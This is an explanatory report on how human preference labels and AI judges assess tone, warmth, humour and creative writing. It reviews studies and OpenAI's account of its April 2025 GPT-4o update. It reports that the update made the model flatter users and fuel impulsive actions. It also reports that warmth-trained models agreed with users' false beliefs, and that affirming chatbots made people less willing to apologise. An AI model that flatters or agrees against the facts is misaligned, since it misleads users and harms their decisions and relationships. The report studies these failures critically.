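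The ensemble's 0.84 isn't directly comparable with the 0.45. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, five people who correlated with one another at 0.45 would reach 5 × 0.45 / (1 + 4 × 0.45), or about 0.80. If the 0.45 describes single raters, most of the ensemble's apparent advantage comes from averaging. These figures also measure only the judges' agreement with one another, and the judges could all be making the same mistake. This is the larger problem, and the one Mukherjee and colleagues found. The correlation with human ratings of real support conversations was about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Even this is a loose check, because the people weren't using the same rubric as the judges. Huang and colleagues accept that their methods don't replace a human trial with the same rubric.

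AltRA-Test provides better evidence for the optimistic view because it compares judges with people. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, adding the judge raised the panel's agreement. Lee and colleagues found that an AI judge agreed with human choices between summaries about as often as another person would. For general preferences and some narrower tasks, a good judge can already do at least as well as an additional typical rater.

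Agreement between two people is the level an ordinary rater reaches, and a judge can exceed it, so it should not be called a ceiling. If two raters' scores correlate only because both reflect the same underlying view, each rater's correlation with that view is the square root of their correlation with each other. On linguistic acceptability, people correlated at 0.357, so a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate with each of them at about 0.60. The judges in the study averaged 0.207. On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated correlation of 0.36 is above a typical rater's 0.28 but well below the corresponding limit of about 0.53.

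The optimistic and pessimistic results are easier to reconcile on a common scale. Applying AltRA-Test's formula to Mukherjee and colleagues' correlations gives only approximate scores, since alpha also penalises a judge for using the scale differently. The mixed panel would score about 0.44 on task quality (the pass mark is 0.42), 0.28 on hallucinations (0.30) and 0.26 on linguistic acceptability (0.29). The average judge would pass on task quality, miss narrowly on hallucinations and fail on linguistic acceptability. Omar and colleagues found similar variation between tasks, so the two studies conflict much less than their headline findings suggest.

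The two studies also differ in the age of their judges, which could affect the result. The five judges that scored Indian-language answers included GPT-4, from 2023, whereas the Gemini models that passed most often in Omar and colleagues' tests date from 2026. Language may matter too, because the gap between how well judges correlated with each other and how well they correlated with people was 0.227 in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu. To separate the effects of model age and language, researchers could give the same current judges matched requests in English and several other languages, with at least three people labelling each pair. Some raters would need to label the same pairs again weeks later to show how much of their disagreement was error, and a fact-checker would have to settle the factual questions independently. If current judges passed in every language on the remaining questions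 of taste, the shortfall that Mukherjee and colleagues measured would look like a weakness of older models. If they still failed where people were consistent, they would be failing to capture a preference that people share.

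## Tone, warmth and conversational style

Judging tone involves several questions, and a program could answer some of them, although tone is often the first example people give of a judgement that only a person can make. When a developer asks raters which of two condolence notes has the better tone, for example, a program could count words, find bullet points and search for a banned phrase such as "at this difficult time". Tact is harder for a program to judge because it depends on who receives the note.

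### What a program can measure

Even reading level has a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The note that offers to cover Sam's meetings has 27 words, 3 sentences and 33 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 2.3. Another note might read, "Chin up, Sam. Your dad had a good run. You will feel fine soon." Its grade is about −2, so it is even easier to read. It is also short and contains no lists or stock phrases, but most people would still find it callous.

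Preference training can greatly change the countable features. Lambert compares how two versions of Tülu 3 explain what RLHF is. The version trained only with SFT wrote four plain paragraphs. The version with preference training gave similar information under bold headings, with 13 list items, even though its developers had used a method that controls for length. Lambert says answers get longer because longer answers can seem more thorough to people judging quickly, and because training follows the average preference of many raters. AI judges can reward the same habits, since Ai2 used AI judges to build Tülu 3's preference pairs.

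Once developers have decided how long an answer should be, they can correct for length without new labels. The chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench, for example, adjust their scores for it. Longer answers are not always more popular. Lambert attributes the high scores of Meta's Llama 3 models on Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, to a more succinct and entertaining style.

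Warmth is harder to measure because it depends on readers as well as the text. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. A preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), approximates warmth by using GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a piece of text is after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". People rated answers from models trained to score higher on this measure as warmer, so it captures some of what people perceive as warmth.

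But it measures whether a note sounds like one from a friend, and "Chin up, Sam" might well sound like one. Condescension depends even more on the reader. The same explanation of how bereavement leave works could help a new employee and insult a colleague who runs HR.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

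OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, explains what changed in training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

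A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the balanced answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

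The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and it also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy at this stage. Some of its expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before release, said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about the change in tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

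The testers noticed something the metrics did not capture, which is a strong argument for having people audit tone. But their warning was vague, and OpenAI does not say how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out well. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much weight to give their unease.

The bad update was also partly caused by users' approval. OpenAI used their thumbs ratings in training, then let their approval in the A/B test outweigh the testers' judgement. Collecting more approval of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

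The episode is weaker evidence about paid preference labelling, because a thumbs-up, unlike the usual preference label, comes from the person who asked the question and concerns a single answer. OpenAI also doesn't say what the primary reward signal was. If it came partly from human preference labels, some human judgements were restraining the sycophancy that others encouraged. OpenAI's account of the causes is an early assessment, and the company hasn't published an experiment that reversed the changes one at a time.

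OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran a controlled experiment to test whether training a model to sound warmer affects its accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They used SFT to train five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. They tested the original and warm versions of each model on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, all of which have answers that can be checked.

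The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions. The original models had error rates from 4% to 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The increase varied with what the user had added to the question.

| What the message contained | Extra errors in the warm models |
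|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees with the claim.

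Warmth seems to cause the loss of accuracy, because training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style did little harm. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to reduce accuracy, but less consistently. Warm answers were shorter on average, but this explained only a small part of the difference. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for a drop in general knowledge in the smallest model, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the problem.

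As with OLMo 3, sycophancy increased during training in which no rater chose between answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it may come from human writing, which often puts kindness ahead of candour, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness when developers first trained the models. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all five models had already been through post-training.

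Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy without preference labels because each question has a known answer. Preference labels might hide the loss if raters preferred sympathetic wrong answers to correct ones. Warmth and accuracy therefore need separate audits, and only the warmth audit depends on how people respond.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either supported them or did not.

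Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. But after the live conversations, those who had received endorsing replies rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

One of the experiments varied style separately from the verdict, making some replies sound warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This fits the results on warmth training if the harm comes from what a reply endorses. A writer can be warm while telling someone they are wrong, but a model trained on warm examples may learn to combine the two less often.

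These experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply because participants tended to read neutrality as approval. Part of the preference for flattery could therefore be a dislike of criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of a model. One version affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and a neutral one presented several perspectives. When asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their chosen version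 gave the most useful advice.

The preference has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Each participant faced ten of 30 tasks and stated an initial leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration favoured the user's leaning. The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to be more sycophantic, and its gap was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weak.

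Talking to the ordinary chatbot also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers to objective questions more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its sycophancy. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on how far apart people's choices were.

These results are compatible. People may enjoy some agreement but find more of it irritating, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the preferred amount. The subject probably also matters. Someone choosing investments wants information that a flatterer may leave out, while someone describing a quarrel may mainly want support. A single measure of how much users like flattery would hide this difference.

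### What a preference label records

A preference label normally records which of two answers a rater favours soon after reading both. The rater may never see what happens when someone acts on the answer. The person rating the condolence note neither sends nor receives it, and doesn't learn whether it comforted Sam.

For a judgement on reflection, the rater could take time to consider Sam's position, look for a fault in each note and explain the choice before recording it. A judgement after use would come from Sam, or from the sender once Sam had replied. Any of these judgements could be recorded as "A is better than B", so a dataset that stores only the winner doesn't show which kind it contains.

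Preference labels from people uninvolved in a dispute can help reduce flattery. In the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues used, onlookers had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, but participants told to imagine being that person gave higher ratings to replies that took that person's side. The usual instruction for raters to put themselves in the user's place could therefore bring back a bias that outsiders might avoid. Developers could instead ask raters which reply would leave the user better able to handle the dispute.

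Waiting before asking people to rate a chatbot may not be enough. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging version, mostly about situations in which approval could be unwise. Throughout the study, people with the affirming version felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral version did. But they rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower, at an average of 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for advice.

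The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and the study detected no difference in how much time people spent with others. Still, the result shows why measuring long-term approval doesn't fully fix the problems of relying on short-term approval. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If it had asked these participants how helpful the affirming chatbot was, it would have received favourable answers for three weeks. The researchers found the possible harm only because they asked about something other than helpfulness.

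People's confidence in their decisions is no better as a substitute. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised that confidence more than the ordinary one did, but reduced errors on objective questions less. To find out whether a tone is good for people, a developer has to decide which effects matter and measure them, and preference labels cover only some of those effects.

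### Training from a written character

Developers increasingly begin with a written description of how a model should behave, an approach known as character or persona training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, revised in 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec both contain such descriptions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note that OpenAI's document calls for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, while Anthropic has described wanting a "warm relationship" with users.

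AI feedback can turn a written description of a model's character into training data, much as Constitutional AI does with written principles. If the description says the model is kind but tells people plainly when they are mistaken, an AI judge can compare replies to requests where that trait matters, such as one from a grieving user with a false belief about a medicine. *Open Character Training* (2025) used related methods and mostly AI-generated data to give open models 11 personas, including a humorous one and a deeply caring one.

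This procedure needs no human preference labels, but its weakness is that it relies on the judge's interpretation of "kind" and "plainly" in each case. If the judge rates replies as kinder when they open with an apology, the model will learn to apologise, much as the Constitutional AI model learned its stock reassurances.

Developers also need to test whether models meet a written standard. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had no evaluation that would have stopped it from releasing a sycophantic model. Once someone has identified the fault, AI judges can do much of the checking. Conlon and Schwardmann had a model count how many considerations in each conversation supported or opposed the user's leaning, and human assistants' ratings correlated strongly with the model's. They used the same method on 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear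 trend towards more sycophancy.

Human comparison is still needed for effects nobody has described yet. OpenAI's testers know the Model Spec well, but the company also relies on their taste and on how a model feels in use. Blind comparisons would make these impressions easier to assess. Testers could talk to the old and new models without knowing which was which, then record which they preferred and what bothered them. If several testers independently disliked the new model, that would be stronger evidence of a problem than one tester's feeling that something was off. OpenAI could then turn their reasons into evaluations for an AI judge to run on every later update.

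### Does letting users choose remove the need for a common standard?

OpenAI said in April 2025 that a single default could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and that it planned to offer several personalities. This approach is sensible for length and format, because a setting can replace human preference labels.

Letting users choose a style works less well when the style changes the substance of an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue from their experiments that offering a menu of styles is unlikely to prevent sycophancy, because most people chose the affirming model even after trying the alternatives. Their participants had only three short exchanges with each version and did not know how the versions differed. They might choose differently if the menu described one option as "agrees with you more often than it should", but nobody has yet shown this.

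Users can't choose a model's tone on behalf of everyone it affects. Someone who asks for a condolence note may have set the model to be blunt, but the bereaved person has to read the result. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person has a stake in whether the model urges an apology but can't change the settings.

The common standard can cover less than everything that makes a good tone. It could let users choose length, format and formality while requiring the model to correct dangerous mistakes in every style. A developer would then test each personality on the same factual questions, with and without the user expressing sadness or a mistaken belief, and compare the error rates. People who chose the warm setting could judge whether it felt warm to them, but they shouldn't be relied on to judge whether its answers were still accurate.

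## Humour and creative writing

Whether a joke works depends on who hears it and when. At a leaving party for Priya, who is late for everything, a colleague says, "The party starts at six, so we told Priya four." If the guests laugh, the joke has worked, and no analysis of its wording could show otherwise. But a guest who has never met Priya may miss the point, and one who heard the same line at the last leaving party may groan.

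An audience's rating measures a joke's success almost directly, because a joke has few aims beyond the response it gets. Ratings of tone are less dependable, since people may enjoy flattering advice that harms them, which makes their approval an unreliable measure of whether the advice is good. For humour, developers need to know whether a cheaper method can predict the audience's rating.

### The parts of a joke that have a right answer

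*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes testing whether models understand jokes by comparing their explanations with ones that people wrote. For example, a model that says the colleagues told Priya four so that she could put out the chairs has misunderstood the joke about Priya. An AI judge can do much of the marking, because it can check the model's explanations against the human ones.

Every week, *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and receives thousands of suggestions, which readers rate as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) used this contest to test whether models could match captions to cartoons, predict which captions readers liked and explain the jokes. Matching has a right answer because the contestant wrote the caption for one cartoon, but only readers can settle which of two fitting captions is funnier.

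Models can do well at matching captions to cartoons and still be mediocre at predicting which captions readers prefer. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, report that OpenAI's o3 picked the right caption from five for 83% of cartoons, compared with 53% for people without special expertise. When o3 had to pick which of two captions readers preferred, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for the same people.

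Being able to explain a joke doesn't help much in predicting which jokes people prefer. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a humour expert judged over 85% of the explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview to capture what was funny about a cartoon. But adding these explanations to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy at picking the more popular caption only from 73% to 76%.

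A program can partly check originality by comparing a new joke with a large collection of old ones and flagging close copies. It would catch the line about Priya if the collection contained a similar one, but it might miss the same idea in different words. A joke that passes isn't necessarily funny, since a random sentence would pass too.

### AI judges and real audiences

AI judges seem to confuse novelty with funniness. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. They collected eight answers to each of 200 prompts. Three came from Oogiri websites, where one had received the most votes, one an average number and one the fewest. Three were jokes by AI models, one was deliberately serious, and one was a popular answer to a different prompt. Four people rated each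 answer's funniness from 0 to 4, along with qualities such as novelty and how relatable it was. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same answers.

The models' funniness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.17 to 0.27 with people's. Disagreement among the human raters would lower these figures, but it can't explain the ratings of individual types of answer.

| Average funniness, 0 to 4 | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
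|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answer with the most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human answer with the fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The models distinguished jokes from answers that weren't meant to be funny, but they barely separated good jokes from bad ones. Gemini rated answers to the wrong prompt almost as highly as the best human jokes. People's funniness ratings were most closely tied to how relatable they found an answer, and the models' ratings to its novelty. Answers to the wrong prompt are unexpected, which may be why Gemini rated them so highly.

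A smaller test with jokes about news headlines also gave poor results. *HumorGen* (2026) reports that an AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of 60 pairs of jokes. With so few pairs, that is within sampling error of the 50% expected by chance. The human consensus was also a weak standard, since all three people agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

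*HumorRank* (2026) describes a leaderboard of models' jokes based on 10,800 comparisons by each AI judge. More AI judgements would not show whether the top-ranked jokes are funny, because only an audience can show that.

AI judges did better in the study by Omar and colleagues, where 9 of 11 could replace a human rater at labelling irony. But recognising irony is more like understanding a joke than predicting who will find it funny.

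### WritingPreferenceBench

WritingPreferenceBench is a larger test of whether reward models and AI judges share people's taste in writing. Researchers from ByteDance, the research community M-A-P and several universities describe it in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). The test contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres that include fiction, poetry, advertising and humour.

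The researchers tried to make creative quality the only reason to prefer one text over another. They had 20 models write five responses to each request, then used an automatic screen to discard about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3, giving 2 to a competent but predictable text and 3 to one creative enough to publish. The researchers added a pair of texts to the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, revealed which one was preferred.

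These rules excluded near-ties and pairs without a majority, although 2–1 splits were still allowed. The benchmark therefore covers clearer choices than a developer would usually face. The control for length also seems imperfect, since the lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones. A model could probably identify some of the preferred texts from length alone.

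Four standard reward models, which return only a score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%. But one standard reward model scored 62.6% in English and the best AI judge scored 68.7%, and neither result could plausibly come from guessing on 1,200 pairs. The paper describes both averages as indistinguishable from chance, which is misleading for the individual models.

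The paper's headline result of 81.8% for reward models that reason before choosing comes from only one of the three such models, and only in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50% and 63% across both languages. Reasoning alone can't explain the best result, because the other two models also reason, as do several of the AI judges, including OpenAI's o3, which scored 48.1% in English. The successful model may have had more suitable training data, but the experiment did not test this.

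The English scores of two standard reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, also need checking. They are identical to the decimal in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average. In the eighth, they are 48.0% and 49.0%. Models that differ so much in size and training are unlikely to match this closely, so somebody probably copied a row by mistake. Standard reward models would still do poorly as a group, since their average would rise only to about 57% even if one of the two had really scored 80%. But the paper also uses the larger model's results to argue that size doesn't help, and that argument is unreliable until someone checks the figures.

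The paper emphasises how much each model's accuracy varies between genres, but some of that variation is noise. The lowest score it cites is AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were about 11 poetry pairs and AceMath got two right.

The humour genre is larger, with about 205 English pairs and 109 Chinese pairs, judging by the published percentages. The next table compares accuracy on humour with accuracy across all genres. The rows for groups of models show simple averages of the published scores.

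| | All genres, English | All genres, Chinese | Humour, English | Humour, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.3% | 53.1% | 56.8% | 49.3% |
| Reasoning reward model RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| Reasoning reward model RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 66.7% |
| Reasoning reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% | 72.9% | 67.9% |
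| Fourteen AI judges | 55.5% | 52.0% | 48.9% | 45.3% |

AI judges were worse at humour than at creative writing in general, and the best reward model scored nearly nine points lower on humour in English. With 205 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. In English, two of the 14 judges scored above that range and three scored below it. Scores that far below chance suggest that some judges favoured a quality the annotators disliked.

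Much of this humour is meant for particular groups, such as fans of a game, a comic or rap music. The annotators knew a range of genres but may not have belonged to those groups. Their scores also reflect a trained standard of creative quality rather than whether the intended readers laughed.

### Learning what one audience likes

The caption contest doesn't have that weakness, because the readers who rate the captions are also their audience. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), each caption receives between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings. Zhou and colleagues used the resulting rankings to test whether a model could learn these readers' taste.

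The researchers set aside 100 of 379 cartoon caption contests for testing and made 5,580 pairs of captions from the other 279. Half of the pairs offered a clear choice between a caption in the top ten and one ranked about 1,000th. The other half were closer, with one caption ranked 30th to 39th and the other 300th to 309th. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to name the caption that readers had ranked higher, given a description of the cartoon, both captions and an explanation of each joke.

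The researchers first tried to get the same result without training by telling models to judge as one of nine personas, including a lawyer, a literature student and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor of The New Yorker. The best persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy by three points on a sample of 200 pairs, which could easily be chance. Training on readers' preferences raised it by about 15 points on the clear choices.

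Vural and colleagues tried to teach the reasoning behind a good caption as well. They trained open models in three stages:

1. The model read discussions by cartoon captionists, along with editors' analyses and guides to writing captions.
2. It learned from worked analyses of cartoons, each of which identified something odd in the picture and explained how the caption made sense of it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the analyses from descriptions by human annotators, and people supervised the checking.
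3. It practised choosing captions through reinforcement learning. The main reward was for choosing the right caption, which in the ranking task meant the one readers preferred. If the choice was correct, an AI judge could add rewards for an analysis that fitted the picture and was well written.

This method used human preferences as the right answers in its third stage. The AI judge assessed only the analysis, partly by checking it against up to ten reference descriptions of each cartoon, and never decided which caption was funnier. This division of work is sensible because the judge handles the part that can be checked against references.

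On pairs from the original 2022 benchmark, the largest trained model picked the readers' favourite 76.1% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. It did much worse on the harder pairs that Zhou and colleagues devised.

| Study | Who or what chose | Clear choices | Close choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o with a prompt only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o trained on readers' preferences | 82.4% | 63.2% |
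| Zhou and colleagues | Average of five experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Vural and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B before training | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Vural and colleagues | The same model after training | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| Vural and colleagues | People without special expertise | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| Vural and colleagues | One expert | 60% | 40% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. Vural and colleagues' models had to interpret the cartoon, whereas GPT-4o worked from a machine-written description that people had checked, correcting the 23.5% of descriptions that contained errors. The human results also differ a great deal, partly because one study had five experts and the other had one. The clear choices were also slightly easier for Zhou and colleagues' experts because one caption was always the overall winner.

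Still, the first study is good evidence that a model can learn the average taste of a defined audience. GPT-4o matched experienced cartoonists and editors at predicting what readers liked, although Mankoff was slightly better, at 85.3%. On close choices, the model and the average expert were each right less than two-thirds of the time. Some of those pairs may be so evenly matched that their ranking is partly luck.

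Each of the 5,580 training pairs also summarises ratings from many readers, so the dataset draws on far more than 5,580 human judgements and contains much less noise from individual tastes. A developer who paid one rater per pair to compare the same number of jokes would get much less reliable data. If those raters agreed as little as the three people in *HumorGen* did, many of the labels would be close to random.

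### Where human labels enter story training

Two projects from 2026 trained reward models for fiction, and they used human preferences in very different proportions.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba started with over 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters had recorded which story was better but not why, so the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each pair in both orders and explain its choice. They used about 1,400 of these explanations for supervised fine-tuning, all from pairs where Gemini had agreed with the screenwriters in both orders. They used the other human labels as the correct answers in reinforcement learning. They also added pairs that no person had labelled, if several AI judges agreed on the winner in both orders.

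The resulting reasoning reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard reward model from the same base model scored 54.1%. The project therefore gives better evidence that reasoning helps than WritingPreferenceBench does, although the reasoning model also had the benefit of Gemini's explanations.

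The gain carried over to the stories. Li and colleagues trained a story-writing model with each reward model, keeping the rest of the method the same. People preferred the stories from the model trained with the reasoning reward model 62.7% of the time. They also preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and chose Gemini's in 25.4%.

The screenwriters' contribution to this is less clear. According to an appendix to the paper, the training preferences came from AI models, which conflicts with the main account. The main experiments also lack a reward model trained only on the AI labels, so we can't tell from them what the human labels added.

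Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, relied much less on people's choices. They built about 100,000 training pairs in four ways:

- For about 6,000 pairs, they compared two human-written stories from the Chinese website Douban and counted the one with more readers as better.
- For about 30,000, they counted a human-written story as better than a version that an AI model had deliberately damaged, for example by changing its ending.
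- For about 10,000, they had AI models continue the same story and counted a continuation as better if the model had seen what the human author wrote next.
- For the rest, an AI judge chose between two AI-written stories.

Only about 6% of the pairs record human readers' preferences. The second and third methods assume that human writing, or help from it, makes a story better. The researchers checked each assumption on only 20 examples, but both are reasonable, and they allow existing fiction to be used as training data without anyone comparing stories.

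Their benchmark asks a model to pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o, the best existing model, succeeded 66.3% of the time, and their best reward model reached 75.0%. Their reward model gives a score without writing out any reasoning, unlike the model in *Rewarding Creativity*, so suitable training data can apparently make up for a simpler design. However, AI judges first ranked the AI-written stories in the benchmark. People then checked that ranking, or ranked the stories from scratch if the judges strongly disagreed. People may accept a plausible ranking that they would not have produced themselves, so the benchmark may reflect AI taste more than its human verification suggests.

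A second test avoids this problem. Xia and colleagues had a model write 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them without seeing a suggested order. The new reward models picked a worse story than the rival reward model did in fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons.

Votes on public websites are another way to collect preferences without paying raters. *LitBench* (2025) describes pairing stories from a Reddit forum with nearly 19 million subscribers, where users write stories to a prompt and vote on them. Other researchers already use it as a standard test. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) reports using 2,480 *LitBench* comparisons.

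Votes come from people who chose to read the stories, which is an advantage over trained annotators, but *Beyond Correctness* points out that votes also reflect popularity and timing. Sakabe and colleagues used two Oogiri websites that run their voting differently. One shows the current vote counts, so early and popular answers may attract extra votes. The other hides rival answers until everyone has submitted and hides the counts until voting ends. A developer who wants to learn what people find funny should prefer votes from the second site, even if there are fewer of them.

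### When taste moves on and outputs grow alike

Accurate preference labels can still lead a model to repeat itself. Each label compares two jokes in isolation, so the rater cannot record that a funny joke becomes tiresome with repetition.

A small preference can cause a lot of repetition. In theory, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model changes the probability of each answer y as follows:

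$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here r(y) is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model can tell 100 jokes and is equally likely to tell any of them. Raters are indifferent between 99 of the jokes, but 60% prefer the remaining one to any other. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that preference into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the favourite's probability by e^4.05, or about 58, relative to the others. Its share of the model's jokes rises from 1% to 58/(58 + 99), or about 37%, even though every label was honest and 40% of raters preferred the alternative.

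Training rarely reaches this theoretical result in practice, but it does push models towards sameness. Zhou and colleagues cite 2023 research in which ChatGPT relied on a small set of jokes it had already learned. Reward models can add to the problem if they give higher scores to the usual style of AI writing. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models were much worse at picking the better story when a person had written it and an AI model had written the alternatives. Training on those scores would push a model towards the kind of story that AI models already write.

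Developers can detect much of a model's repetition without preference labels. They can ask it for the same kind of joke 100 times and have a program count close copies, or have an AI judge group the jokes by their underlying idea. People are more useful for deciding how much the repetition matters. Raters could read ten jokes from each model and say which set they would rather keep reading. Labels could then reflect boredom, which the usual comparison of two jokes leaves out.

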